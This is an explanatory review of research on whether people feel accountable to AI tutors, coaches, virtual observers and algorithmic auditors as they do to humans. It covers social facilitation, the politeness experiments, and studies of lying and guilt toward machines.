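# Does accountability to an AI motivate people the way accountability to humans does?

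## What accountability is and how it motivates people

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it. A pupil expects the teacher to ask about the homework, a borrower expects a call when a payment is late, and an employee expects a manager to read the report. People often work harder, keep more of their promises and behave more honestly when they expect someone to check. Until recently, that someone was nearly always a person. AI systems now tutor students, coach people toward career and weight goals, score writing, call borrowers about overdue loans and supervise workers. Researchers have begun to test whether people respond to these systems as they would to a human in the same role. The answer matters for how well humans and AI systems can oversee each other, and for how much work will remain for people whose jobs include holding others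 accountable.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, treat accountability as a set of variables: "who must answer to whom for what", under which ground rules, and with which consequences for passing or failing. According to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a person usually explains what they did, the audience may then ask questions and pass judgment, and good or bad consequences may follow. A chatbot can easily ask for an explanation and question it, but whether its judgment has consequences depends on what its owner has connected it to, such as a grade, a wage or a credit record.

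Felt accountability is how answerable a person reports feeling, which may not match what they do. Someone can sincerely tell a researcher that they feel answerable to a coach and still do no more than before.

### Why answering to someone raises effort

Accountability motivates people most obviously through consequences. A worker whose bonus depends on a reviewer's verdict has a reason to work even if they don't care what the reviewer thinks of them. The strength of this incentive depends on both the size of the bonus and how well the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Suppose a human reviewer pays a $100 bonus for 90% of careful reports and 40% of careless ones. Taking care then raises the writer's expected bonus by (0.9 − 0.4) × $100 = $50. If the reviewer instead pays the same bonus for 70% of both, taking care adds nothing. An AI reviewer that pays it for 95% of careful reports and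 25% of careless ones increases the gain from taking care to $70, so a writer motivated only by the bonus would work harder for the AI than for the human.

Rewards can also lead people to focus on whatever the judge measures. Tetlock and Mellers recount that division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. To keep earnings rising, the managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services, at a cost to the firm.

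People also care how they look to others. When people change their behavior because they believe they are being watched or judged, psychologists call it an audience effect. A mere presence effect is a change in performance caused by someone else's presence, even if that person is not watching, as when a colleague is reading at the next desk. Experimenters have looked for both effects using virtual characters, called agents when a computer controls them and avatars when a person does.

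Unlike concern for one's image, obligation can motivate people even when nobody is watching. Someone who has made a promise or accepted a favor may feel they owe something. The "computers as social actors" thesis holds that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers that give social cues, which suggests they might feel obligated to computers too.

Accountability can also motivate people by making them feel that someone cares. Self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, calls the need to feel connected to and cared about by others "relatedness." The theory of supportive accountability similarly holds that people stick with health apps and other digital programs when a trusted, caring person expects them to. On this view, a reminder motivates people partly because of who sent it, and the same words from a machine might motivate them less.

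We have no reason to expect an AI to do equally well on all of these channels. It could match or beat a human judge on consequences and accuracy, which depend only on what it detects and what it can trigger, but image, obligation and care depend on what people believe the AI is. So unless a study measures the channels separately, finding that people work hard under an AI supervisor is little evidence of whether they feel they owe it anything.

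### What accountability does between humans

Even with a human audience, accountability does not reliably improve what people do. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 subjects for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some subjects answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their opinions in a taped conversation with another subject. The experimenters told some of this second group that their partner was a consistent liberal, told others that the partner was a consistent conservative, and told the rest nothing about the partner's politics. Some subjects wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and others afterwards.

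The results supported three predictions about how people respond to having to explain themselves to a stranger. Subjects who knew the partner's views shifted their own toward them, which is the easiest way to avoid an awkward conversation. Subjects who did not know the partner's views, and had not yet committed themselves, thought in more complex ways, recognizing several sides of an issue and trying to anticipate objections. Once accountable subjects had taken a stand, they put most of their thinking into defending it.

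*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The forms that do are quite specialized. People must expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

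These conditions matter for AI judges. If a student thinks little of a scoring program's judgment, the condition of respect isn't met. A student who believes they know what the program rewards can tailor their work to it without feeling anything toward the program, just as a subject facing a known liberal can shift their answers to match.

Later studies found mixed effects. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most common effect was that accountable people took longer to decide. A study by the Accountable Governance project gave professional regulators and students a task with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountable regulators took more time, recalled the information more accurately and did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and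 von Helversen found that having to justify how they made a judgment changed neither people's accuracy nor the strategies they used (*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*). Hall (2015), reviewing research on felt accountability, lists harms including more age stereotyping, flawed performance evaluations and worse outcomes for employees with abusive supervisors.

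Making people's effort visible to each other can reduce it. In *Personal accountability and cooperation in teams*, 180 subjects worked online in groups of four over three weeks, translating letters into numbers and splitting the proceeds equally. Half of the time, on average, a random number replaced what a member had produced. In some groups, everyone learned whether a teammate's low output reflected low effort or bad luck. Those groups produced much less than groups without that information, and their effort fell faster over time. The likely reason is that people who would happily work alongside others cut back once they know for certain that a teammate is slacking. The subjects answered to one another and had no supervisor, so the result does not carry over directly to an AI manager, but any AI system that shows workers each other's effort could have the same effect.

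The evidence is more encouraging where people already have a goal and need help sticking to it. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants. The experiments assigned people to groups at random, so a later difference between groups reflects the treatment or luck rather than who chose to take part. One group received a program that prompted them to check their progress toward a goal such as lower blood pressure, weight loss or more exercise.

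On average, these programs improved goal attainment by d = 0.40. This effect size, written d or SD, is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations of the outcome. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.40 means the average person in the program did better than about 66% of the comparison group.

Within that average, the effect was 0.55 for programs in which people monitored their progress in public, 0.47 for those in which they reported it to someone, and only 0.19 for those in which they kept the information to themselves. The gap may not be due to accountability alone, because the programs also differed in other ways and were not randomly assigned to be public or private. Harkin and colleagues suggest other explanations, including public commitment, concern for appearances and a wish to please the experimenter,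 and they call for studies that compare reported and unreported monitoring directly.

The overall figure of 0.40 may also be somewhat high. Journals tend to publish successes, and a standard correction for the missing studies lowers the figure to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues consider that correction too large, because the method can underestimate effects when results vary as much as these do. Experiments with at least 35 people per group gave 0.33, which seems a fairer estimate than 0.40 or 0.19.

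Monitoring programs that nobody delivered face to face had larger effects on goal attainment (0.54) than programs that researchers delivered (0.35). Progress monitoring therefore does not seem to require a person to be physically present, though it may still depend on someone reading the reports from a distance. Tracking a behavior such as snacking had a large effect on behavior (0.79) but no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight (0.14), so what a coach asks about may matter a good deal, whether the coach is a human or an AI.

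Harkin and colleagues also tested mediation, which is whether a treatment works through some intermediate change, by checking how much of its effect disappears after controlling for that change. In the 21 experiments with the necessary data, more frequent monitoring explained part of the programs' benefit. Researchers use the same method to argue that an AI coach works by making people feel accountable. This is weaker evidence than the trial itself because participants are randomly assigned to the coach but not to feeling accountable. People who were going to succeed anyway may also be the ones who report feeling accountable.

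### The AI as final audience and as a human's instrument

Sometimes an AI is the final audience for a person's work. When a student practices at home with a tutoring program and nobody reads the transcript, the student is accountable only to the program or to themselves. If a school uses the same program and it sends the teacher a weekly summary, the student may work hard out of concern for the teacher's opinion while feeling nothing toward the program. Similarly, an AI debt collector calls on behalf of a lender that can report a default, and an AI supervisor works for an employer that can dismiss people. Effort in these cases may come from ordinary accountability to humans, with the AI as an intermediary.

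The kind of accountability that affects behavior depends on what people believe. A worker who wrongly assumes that the boss reads every log is accountable in this sense, while one who doesn't know that the boss reads them is not.

Experiments have a version of this problem because participants usually know that researchers will look at the data. Tetlock and colleagues tried to remove that audience in their anonymous condition by having subjects sign with a number of their own choosing and telling them that researchers at another institution would analyze the answers. An experiment on accountability to AI needs something similar to rule out the possibility that participants made an effort because of the researchers rather than the AI.

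### Four comparisons

An AI coach supplies structure, information and reminders as well as accountability, so comparing it with no coach can show whether it helps but not whether accountability is the reason. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) partly addressed this problem by adding a group that answered a written questionnaire on the same topics the AI coach covered. The trial had no group with a human coach, so it cannot show whether a person would have done better.

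Comparing an AI with a human shows what happens in practice when one replaces the other. But a human tutor and an AI tutor differ in speed, patience, knowledge and availability as well as in being human, and the effects of these differences can cancel out.

A source label tells people who is judging or helping them, whether or not it is true. Researchers can isolate the effect of that belief by giving participants the same content under an "AI" or a "human" label. This design most closely matches the question of whether people feel they owe a machine what they owe a person. It does not show why the label has an effect, because people may expect a human judge to be fairer, warmer or more able to punish them. It also fails if participants do not believe the label.

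Comparing an AI alone with an AI plus a human shows what the person adds. But the person usually brings extra help as well as extra expectation, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

These comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a school gives students a mathematics workbook and counts the exercises they finish each week. The weekly counts have a standard deviation of 10.

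| Group | Exercises per week |
|---|---|
| Workbook only | 10 |
| AI tutor, labelled AI | 14 |
| The same AI tutor, labelled human | 17 |
| Human tutor | 14 |
| AI tutor, labelled AI, plus a weekly call from a teacher | 19 |

Students with the AI tutor completed 4 more exercises than students with no tutor (d = 0.4), and the same number as students with the human tutor. Labeling the tutor as human added 3 exercises (d = 0.3), and a call from the teacher added 5 (d = 0.5).

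All four results can be true at once. Suppose good tutoring adds 4 exercises a week and the belief that a person is paying attention adds 3, but the human tutor's slow replies subtract 3. The human tutor then ties with the AI. The teacher's call restores the 3 exercises that come from human attention and adds 2 through extra help. A school that had compared only the AI and the human tutor would conclude that its students do not care who is asking, even though they do 3 more exercises a week for someone they believe to be a person.

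## Being watched by a virtual character

When others are watching, people tend to be faster at easy tasks, and slower and less accurate at hard ones. Psychologists call this pattern social facilitation. If a computer-run character produces the same pattern, people are responding to it at least partly as they would to a person. That would not show that they feel accountable to it, because psychologists disagree about whether the pattern has anything to do with being judged.

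### Human observers

In 1965 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that the mere presence of other people increases "drive," a state of arousal that makes people more likely to do whatever they have practiced most. The practiced response is usually right on easy tasks and wrong on hard ones. By this account, a pianist should play a familiar piece better and sight-read worse when a visitor is present, even if the visitor has no opinion about the music.

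In 1968, Nickolas Cottrell and colleagues agreed about drive, but argued that an observer increases it only if they can evaluate the performance. They blindfolded bystanders to separate the effect of being evaluated from that of someone merely being present. But *Deconstructing Mere Presence and Audience Effect During Videoconferencing* (Sutskova, Senju and Smith, 2025) cites later experiments in which blindfolded or busy bystanders still changed performance. A third explanation is that an observer competes with the task for attention.

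Social facilitation is a form of accountability only in Cottrell's version. If Zajonc is right, or if observers are just distracting, an AI character could change how well someone works even if they don't care how it evaluates them.

The effect is also small. Bond and Titus (1983), in *Social facilitation*, combined 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants and found that the presence of others explained between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in a typical experiment, or roughly d = 0.11 to 0.35 for two groups of equal size. Their presence sped up simple work and made complex work slower and less accurate. It also made simple work slightly more accurate, but that result could disappear if enough researchers had left null findings unpublished. Physiological arousal rose only when the task was complex, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the presence of others always raises it.

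An experiment that compares two separate groups needs about 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. Most of the experiments with virtual observers are far smaller.

### Virtual observers

The clearest positive result comes from *Social Facilitation Effects of Virtual Humans* (Park and Catrambone, 2007). The experimenters gave 108 students easy and hard anagrams, mazes and arithmetic problems. Each student worked alone, next to a human observer, and next to a second monitor showing a computer-generated head that blinked and breathed. The experimenters described the head as an artificial intelligence that was there to learn about the tasks and catch mistakes in them, not to learn how the student worked.

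On all three kinds of task, students solved easy problems faster when the virtual head was present than when they were alone, and hard problems more slowly. The human observer had a significantly larger effect than the head in three of the six comparisons, and the other three showed no clear difference between the two.

In a later study, *Social Responses to Virtual Humans* (2021), also with 108 students, the same researchers sometimes replaced the virtual human with a slowly rotating shape, which they also described as an AI observer. Students again did easy work faster and hard work more slowly with a virtual human than they did alone or next to the shape. On hard arithmetic, the virtual human slowed students by d = 0.84 and a real person slowed them by d = 1.26. Students heard essentially the same description of both the shape and the virtual human, so the thought of an AI analyzing their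 screen cannot have been enough to produce the effect. They seem to have been reacting to a face or a voice.

Other researchers have had trouble finding the pattern. *Can Virtual Observers Affect Our Behavior?* (Sterna, Strojny and Rębilas, 2019) reviewed 13 experiments that compared people working alone with people working in front of virtual characters. Only Park and Catrambone's 2007 experiment showed both halves of the pattern. Three others found only an improvement, four found only a decline and five found no effect. Three of the five null results came from one paper, in which the researchers told participants that the observer was not interested in their performance, though Park and Catrambone had told their students much the same thing.

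Sterna and colleagues also pooled the results, using Hedges' g, a version of d that corrects for small samples. On average, virtual observers changed performance by 0.18 on easy tasks (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.64), where a positive number means improvement, and by −0.18 on hard tasks (−0.40 to 0.04). Both intervals include zero, but they also include most or all of the range that Bond and Titus found for human observers, so we can't tell from these experiments whether virtual observers have no effect or the same small effect as human ones.

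A 2024 visual-search experiment measured arousal directly. Participants wore virtual reality headsets and had 20 seconds per search to find a letter C among either 476 or 1,848 small circles. In half the trials, a realistic human character stood at the edge of their view, facing them rather than the search area. The researchers did not say whether a person or a computer controlled the character. They excluded 11 of the 54 participants, mostly because the sensors failed.

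The character increased participants' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, but on average changed neither their speed nor their accuracy. When it was present, higher arousal went with lower accuracy (p = 0.035, where p is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). When it was absent, arousal and accuracy were unrelated. A character with no apparent interest in the task still aroused people, which gives Zajonc's account some support. Higher arousal also went with lower accuracy on hard searches but not easy ones, which broadly fits the theory. The support is weak, though, because the character's effect on the link between arousal and accuracy did not reliably differ between easy and hard searches.

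A character's appearance may matter more than what it can do. In *Fake people, real effects*, Durnez, Bombeke and colleagues had 59 people in virtual reality tap eight spheres as they lit up. In some blocks the spheres followed a learnable sequence. One group worked in an empty room, another faced four computer-generated onlookers, and a third faced four real people in a video that looped every few seconds. Between the first and last learnable blocks, times fell by 13% in the empty-room group and 12% in the group with computer-generated onlookers. The group facing the video showed no sign of learning the sequence. A looped recording cannot judge anyone, so it probably interfered with learning by distracting or unsettling people.

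### Separating presence from watching

Most of these experiments cannot distinguish a mere presence effect from an audience effect, because the character is both present and apparently watching. Sutskova and colleagues designed three experiments to separate these effects, using the same kind of puzzle in all three. In the easy version, people decide whether shapes or textures match. In the hard version, they decide whether two pairs of images change in the same way. They have about three and a half seconds to answer.

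Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2022), in *Impact of Video-Mediated Online Social Presence and Observance on Cognitive Performance*, tested people at home over video calls. One group saw live video of a researcher. The other two groups saw a cartoon character. One was told that the researcher controlled it, and the other that an AI did. The researcher controlled it in both groups, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of what people were told. Everyone solved puzzles alone, with their on-screen companion turned away, and with the companion marking their answers.

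People got 82.0% of the hard puzzles right with a companion and 77.6% alone, and they were also faster with a companion. Company made no difference on the easy puzzles. The result on the hard puzzles is the opposite of the usual pattern, in which company makes people do worse on hard tasks. Sutskova and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the hard puzzles as a challenge, which seems plausible given how many they solved.

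The most striking result was that people did best with the AI companion, worst with the real human, and in between with the human-controlled cartoon. The difference between the AI and human groups was statistically significant (p = 0.014), while the difference between the two cartoon groups was not. It would be easy to conclude that people work better when an AI is watching. But the accuracy figures for the hard puzzles suggest otherwise:

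| Companion | Not watching | Watching | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher on video | 72.5% | 78.6% | +6.1 |
| Cartoon, labelled human | 80.0% | 80.6% | +0.6 |
| Same cartoon, labelled AI | 87.2% | 86.4% | −0.8 |

The AI group led the human group by 14.7 points when nobody was watching but by only 7.8 points when the companion was watching, so the AI's attention does not explain the lead. With just 18 people in each group, the AI group may simply have been better at puzzles. Sutskova and colleagues suggest instead that people who knew a real person would mark their work at some point were anxious throughout.

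The last column is the better measure of an audience effect, and the human came closest to having one on that measure (p = 0.06). But the experiment found no significant evidence that the effect of watching differed between the three companions.

The second experiment moved the puzzles into virtual reality. Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2023), in *Cognitive Impact of Social Virtual Reality*, told some participants that a researcher would monitor them at times and others that an AI would. Each participant shared the virtual room with a human figure, a camera on a tripod or an office fan that turned in the same way. Messages on a virtual screen announced when the monitoring started and stopped. Nobody was actually monitoring them, and the figure, camera and fan all followed recorded animations. The analysis covered 103 people.

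The human figure made people worse at the hard puzzles. They got 81.5% right with the figure, 91.0% with the camera and 87.8% with the fan. It did not seem to matter whether they thought a person or an AI controlled the figure, so the effect of presence here seems to come from the figure's body rather than from who they thought controlled it.

Monitoring also hurt, and the effect looked larger under the human label:

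| Supposed observer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | −1.5 (p = 0.021) | 54 ms slower (p < 0.001) |
| AI | −0.3 (p = 0.62) | 32 ms slower (p = 0.040) |

This is weaker support than Sutskova and colleagues suggest for the view that people react to monitoring by a human mind and not by an AI. Monitoring by the supposed AI also slowed people down. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't show that the groups differ. The planned test of whether the label changed the effect of monitoring on easy and hard puzzles was not significant for either accuracy (p = 0.87) or speed (p = 0.47). The results are consistent with a human observer having somewhat more effect than an AI one, but also with the two having the same effect.

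The 2025 experiment went back to video calls and tested three parts of being watched: whether participants could see the researcher's cartoon avatar, whether the researcher could see them on camera, and whether the researcher could see their screen. Twenty-seven people solved puzzles with each of these switched on or off. Seeing the avatar had no effect. Appearing on camera raised accuracy from 82.9% to 85.1%. Sharing the screen made people about 49 milliseconds faster on easy puzzles but had no clear effect overall.

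On a video call, being visible to someone mattered whether or not participants could see that person's face. An AI supervisor that reads a worker's screen without appearing on it could have the same effect, but Sutskova and colleagues didn't test an AI. Participants also saw their own image whenever the camera was on, so seeing themselves, rather than being watched, may have made them more careful.

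### Agents and avatars

Combining experiments helps when each one has few participants. Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues collected 20 virtual reality studies, with 911 participants in total, that compared how people respond to agents and avatars. They analyzed three outcomes separately.

The largest difference was in social presence, the sense of being with someone. People felt more of it when they believed a person was controlling the character (g = 0.65), so the average person in the avatar groups reported more social presence than about 74% of people in the agent groups. People also rated avatars more favorably, though the difference was smaller (g = 0.30). The studies showed no reliable difference in how people behaved toward the characters.

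Felnhofer and colleagues conclude that deliberate responses depend on who people think controls the character, while automatic behavior does not. If so, people could feel less accountable to an AI even when they behave as they would toward a human. But finishing homework or repaying a loan takes sustained, deliberate effort, so it may depend more on beliefs about the observer than automatic behavior toward a character in a headset does.

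Experiments on individual performance have produced conflicting results about whether it matters if a human or a computer controls the virtual character. Sterna and colleagues describe one by Hoyt, Blascovich and Swinth (2003), in which assistants walked into the room, put on headsets and said they were about to join the participant as the virtual characters. Participants then did worse on an unfamiliar task than people working alone. The same characters had no such effect when the experimenter said a computer was running them. But when Zanbaka and colleagues (2007) gave 85 students mathematics problems, a character the students knew was computer-controlled impaired their work on the hard problems about as much as a real person did.

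### Why the results conflict

Small samples probably account for much of the disagreement. If the true effect is around d = 0.2, experiments with 18 people per group will usually miss it, and those that detect an effect will tend to overestimate its size.

Many participants also had a human observer. In the 2024 search experiment, an experimenter stayed in the room. Sterna and colleagues could not determine whether an experimenter was present in four of the ten papers they reviewed, and they list the experimenter's presence as a weakness of Park and Catrambone's. van Meurs, Greve and Strauss, who reviewed 82 studies of how observers affect physical tasks, also stress the experimenter's influence. If an experimenter stays throughout, even participants in the "alone" condition are observed, which makes it harder to see what a virtual observer adds. This could explain some of the null results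 but does not easily explain the positive ones.

It is often unclear who participants thought was watching. In 5 of the 13 experiments in the review, the researchers did not tell participants whether a person or a computer controlled the character. Sutskova and colleagues did tell them, and then excluded those who did not believe it, including 19 in the virtual reality experiment. This makes it clearer who the remaining participants thought was watching, but the groups are no longer strictly random, because people who doubt that an AI is watching may differ from people who doubt that a human is.

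The tasks are also a problem. Durnez and colleagues point out that participants usually practice the easy task until they are good at it, which leaves little room for an observer to improve their performance. In Sutskova and colleagues' virtual reality experiment, people got 94% of the easy puzzles right.

Finally, many of these experiments played down judgment. To isolate the effect of mere presence, researchers told participants that the observer had no interest in them, or made it look away. None of the experiments described here used a language model that could read and criticize someone's work, and no participant stood to lose a grade or a wage. If Cottrell was right that observers affect people because they can evaluate them, an AI that marks essays or reports to a manager could have a much larger effect than an animated head on a second monitor.

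## Politeness, guilt and honesty toward computers

Researchers have studied whether people feel they owe a computer courtesy, a returned favor or the truth. The results seem to conflict. In studies from the 1990s, people appeared to be polite to computers and to repay their help. In later experiments, people often lied to machines more readily than to humans, and expected to feel less guilty about it.

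### The founding experiments

The computers-as-social-actors (CASA) thesis began with an observation about politeness. People speak more kindly about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. Reeves and Nass (1996) suggest that if they phoned a reader to ask about their book, the reader would probably say it was fine, but might be less positive if someone else called. They report that people are polite to computers in the same way.

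*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) describes the best-known experiment. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeats it and sets out the procedure in detail. In the original, a computer showed Stanford undergraduates 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what they already knew. It then gave them a 12-question test, told them all that they had got eight right, and praised its own teaching. It had no face or voice and never called itself "I." Ten students then rated its performance on the same computer, and ten others did so on an identical computer in another room.

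The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Ratings also varied less on the same computer, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The difference in averages is roughly d = 1.6, which is very large for a social effect, but it comes from only 20 people.

In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) measured how much work people would do for a computer rather than how kindly they spoke of it. They gave 76 subjects two tasks that seemed unrelated. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the subject needed, and returned either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, subjects could help a computer build a color palette by comparing as many colors on the screen as they chose. Half of them did this on the computer they had already used, and half on a second, identical one.

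Subjects who had received good help did an average of 11.0 comparisons for the computer that had helped them, while those who switched computers did 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds, compared with 60) and made fewer mistakes. Among subjects who had received mediocre help, those who stayed on the same computer made more mistakes than those who switched, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation.

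The result could reflect a good mood rather than gratitude. People who have just had a good experience with a machine may be happier in front of it, and these subjects did report feeling happier. Fogg and Nass also report an oddly large t = 14.6 for the number of comparisons. With 19 people per group, that would mean a difference of about 4.7 standard deviations, so they may have labeled a different statistic as t.

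Nass and Moon (2000) describe politeness and reciprocity toward computers as overlearned habits. Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so cues such as praise trigger automatic social responses even when they come from a computer. They expected this of everyone, regardless of age or knowledge of computers. None of the three researchers thought that people believe computers have feelings.

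### Later tests

If the response is automatic, it should not wear off as computers become familiar. Heyselaar tested this in 2022 with 132 participants at a Dutch university, using the original script and a plain desktop computer. The average rating was 5.7 in both groups, with similar spread. Given the sample size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about d = −0.4 to d = 0.3, which rules out an effect as large as the original but not a small one.

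Heyselaar concludes that people treat technology as social only while it is new, and that they will stop treating chatbots and robots this way, as they stopped with desktops. But the original difference may instead have been mostly chance, and a failed replication is consistent with both explanations. Heyselaar also cites studies in which people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. These fit the novelty explanation but support it only weakly, since it's hard to see why a chatbot would have been old technology in 2003, or why robots would have stopped being new between 2016 and 2021. Heyselaar also notes that participants may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared data.

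Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, proposed extending the thesis. People who spend enough time with machines may develop separate social scripts for them, according to the summary of this line of work in *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*. A social script is a routine, such as thanking someone for help, that people follow without deciding to. On this view, someone might follow a script for courtesy that they learned from chatbots, and this courtesy need not carry the obligations that courtesy between humans does.

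Some studies have found that people make less social effort with machines than with humans, even when little is at stake. In Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), participants did more to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer when they thought it was human than when they thought it was a computer. *One size fits all?* tested social mindfulness, or everyday consideration for others, toward robots. People were not considerate toward robots in the way they are toward humans, even after the researchers adapted the test's setting and materials to suit a robot.

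It is less clear what to expect with language models. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the original thesis will hold for them, because they are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. But politeness to a chatbot is poor evidence of obligation, because users may be polite out of habit or in the hope of getting better answers. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which exaggerated politeness brought no reliable benefit and the best level of politeness varied by language.

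### Lying to a person and to a machine

Honesty is a better test than politeness of what people feel they owe, because being honest can cost them money. For *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 people recruited through two universities in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home. Each toss they reported as successful earned them 2 Swiss francs, or about $2. Nobody could check the reports, and the researchers promised not to ask any questions about them.

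The researchers could not tell whether any particular person had lied, but they could estimate how much a group lied. About half of all tosses should succeed. If people report a share p as successful, and nobody lies against their own interest, the excess p − 0.5 must come from the half that failed. The cheating rate, meaning the share of failed tosses reported as successes, is therefore (p − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2p − 1. A group that reports 62% successes has a cheating rate of 24%.

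| How people reported | Year | Reported successes | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a person | 2013 | 53.5% | 7.0% |
| Text chat with a person | 2013 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Online form | 2013 | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| Call to a person | 2014 | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| Call to a voice robot | 2014 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 2014 | 61.3% | 22.6% |

The University of Michigan School of Information, where Cohn works, pools these groups and puts the cheating rate at 9% with a person and 22% with a machine. Whether people spoke or typed made little difference. The robot played recordings of the experimenters' voices, so a human voice alone did not keep people honest.

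The likely reason is that people care about their image. An honest person gets eight or more successes only 5.5% of the time, so a report that high looks suspicious. Such reports came from 8.4% of people who reported to a human and 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Reports of six or seven successes, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups. Maréchal and colleagues also asked 156 other people to imagine taking part, who expected to care much less about what the experimenter thought of them when reporting to the robot (by about 1.5 standard deviations).

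The experimenters knew everyone's name and paid everyone afterwards, so a human eventually saw even the reports made to a machine. The difference was whether a human was present when people lied. A human who only sees the report later and cannot prove anything seems to encourage honesty much less than a human on the line.

A second experiment tested whether cheaters prefer machines. People first reported a round of tosses under identical conditions, then chose between a call and an online form for another round. About half chose each, but people were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had reported in the first round. People who report more successes are more likely to have lied, so cheaters apparently expect to feel more comfortable when no person is there.

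Maréchal and colleagues cite two studies, by Abeler and colleagues (2014) and by Conrads and Lotz (2015), that found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer. They object that both studies changed the medium and the presence of a person at the same time. But their own comparison of the call with the online form also changed both, and it showed a large difference, so the objection doesn't explain why the earlier studies found none.

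People's lower concern for their image in front of a machine, which makes it easier to lie to one for money, may also make them more willing to tell it something embarrassing. *It's only a computer* (2014) argues that people in a clinical interview will be less afraid to disclose things about themselves to a virtual interviewer.

### When lies can be caught

Outside the laboratory, liars may get caught, and people may think humans and machines differ in how well they catch them. Ethan LaMothe and Donna Bobek (2020) gave 211 participants a story about a taxpayer with $5,000 of income that nobody had reported to the authorities. Either tax software or a human preparer asked the taxpayer about additional income. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, participants thought the taxpayer was significantly more likely to hide the money from the software. They felt less social connection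 with the software, but they also thought a human was more likely to detect the lie. Fear of detection could therefore explain the result as much as any sense of obligation. Participants were also predicting what an imaginary taxpayer would do, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) controlled the risk of detection. Their 170 participants privately saw a randomly drawn number and reported it, earning more money for higher reports. Either a person or an algorithm then checked the reports and could impose a large penalty for a false one. Some participants knew exactly how the check worked, and others did not. Roughly 40% to 60% of each group cheated, and the type of auditor had no clear effect on whether people cheated. The table shows how many points cheaters added to their number on average.

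| Auditor | Rules known | Rules unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Algorithm | 2.4 | 3.7 |

When people knew the rules, they told lies of about the same size to the human auditor and the algorithm. People who know the odds can treat a lie as a bet, so it hardly matters who checks it. When they did not know the rules, they told significantly bigger lies to the algorithm. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that overreporting to a person then feels wrong, while overreporting to an algorithm feels more like gambling. Nearly all participants considered humans more prone to error, so the bigger lies don't seem to come from a belief that the algorithm was error-prone. Still, only 82 people cheated, or about 20 per group, so the 0.6-point gap could easily change in a larger experiment.

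Two other experiments found that people were less honest with machines. Murakami and Taguchi's *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?* reports lower compliance when the auditor was a computer than when it was another participant. In an experiment by Biener and Waeber (2024), cited by Protte and Mir Djawadi, people reported random draws more honestly to a human than to a chatbot.

### Guilt

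Guilt is a better sign of obligation than concern for one's image, because people can feel guilty when nobody knows what they did. In four studies, *AI increases unethical consumer behavior* (Kim et al., 2023) found that people were more inclined to act unethically as customers when dealing with AI or robots than with humans. The data best fit the explanation that people expected to feel less guilty. Differences in how warm, competent or good at detecting misconduct the agents seemed did not account for the effect.

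In these studies, giving the AI humanlike features reduced unethical behavior, but the recorded voice in the coin-toss experiment made no difference. The two results may be compatible, since a recording that reads out prompts is not very humanlike. In *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters*, customers behaved worse toward an AI presented as a servant than toward one presented as a partner, so the AI's role may matter too.

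People can think it is wrong to cheat a machine without expecting to feel bad about it. Petisca, Paiva and Esteves (2020), in *Perceptions of people's dishonesty towards robots*, asked 164 people to judge five stories in which someone stole from or lied to a human or a robot. When the victim was a human selling snacks at a university, people rated theft from the cash basket at 5.7 on a six-point scale of dishonesty. When it was a robot, they rated it at about 5.2. In a story about false tax reporting, they judged lying to a robot that worked without human help more harshly than lying to a human. But when the researchers asked how guilty they would feel about being dishonest toward various parties, the robot came last:

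| Dishonest toward | Expected guilt (1 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Brother | 5.57 |
| Friend | 5.56 |
| University | 4.55 |
| Stranger | 4.09 |
| Government | 3.93 |
| Robot | 3.14 |

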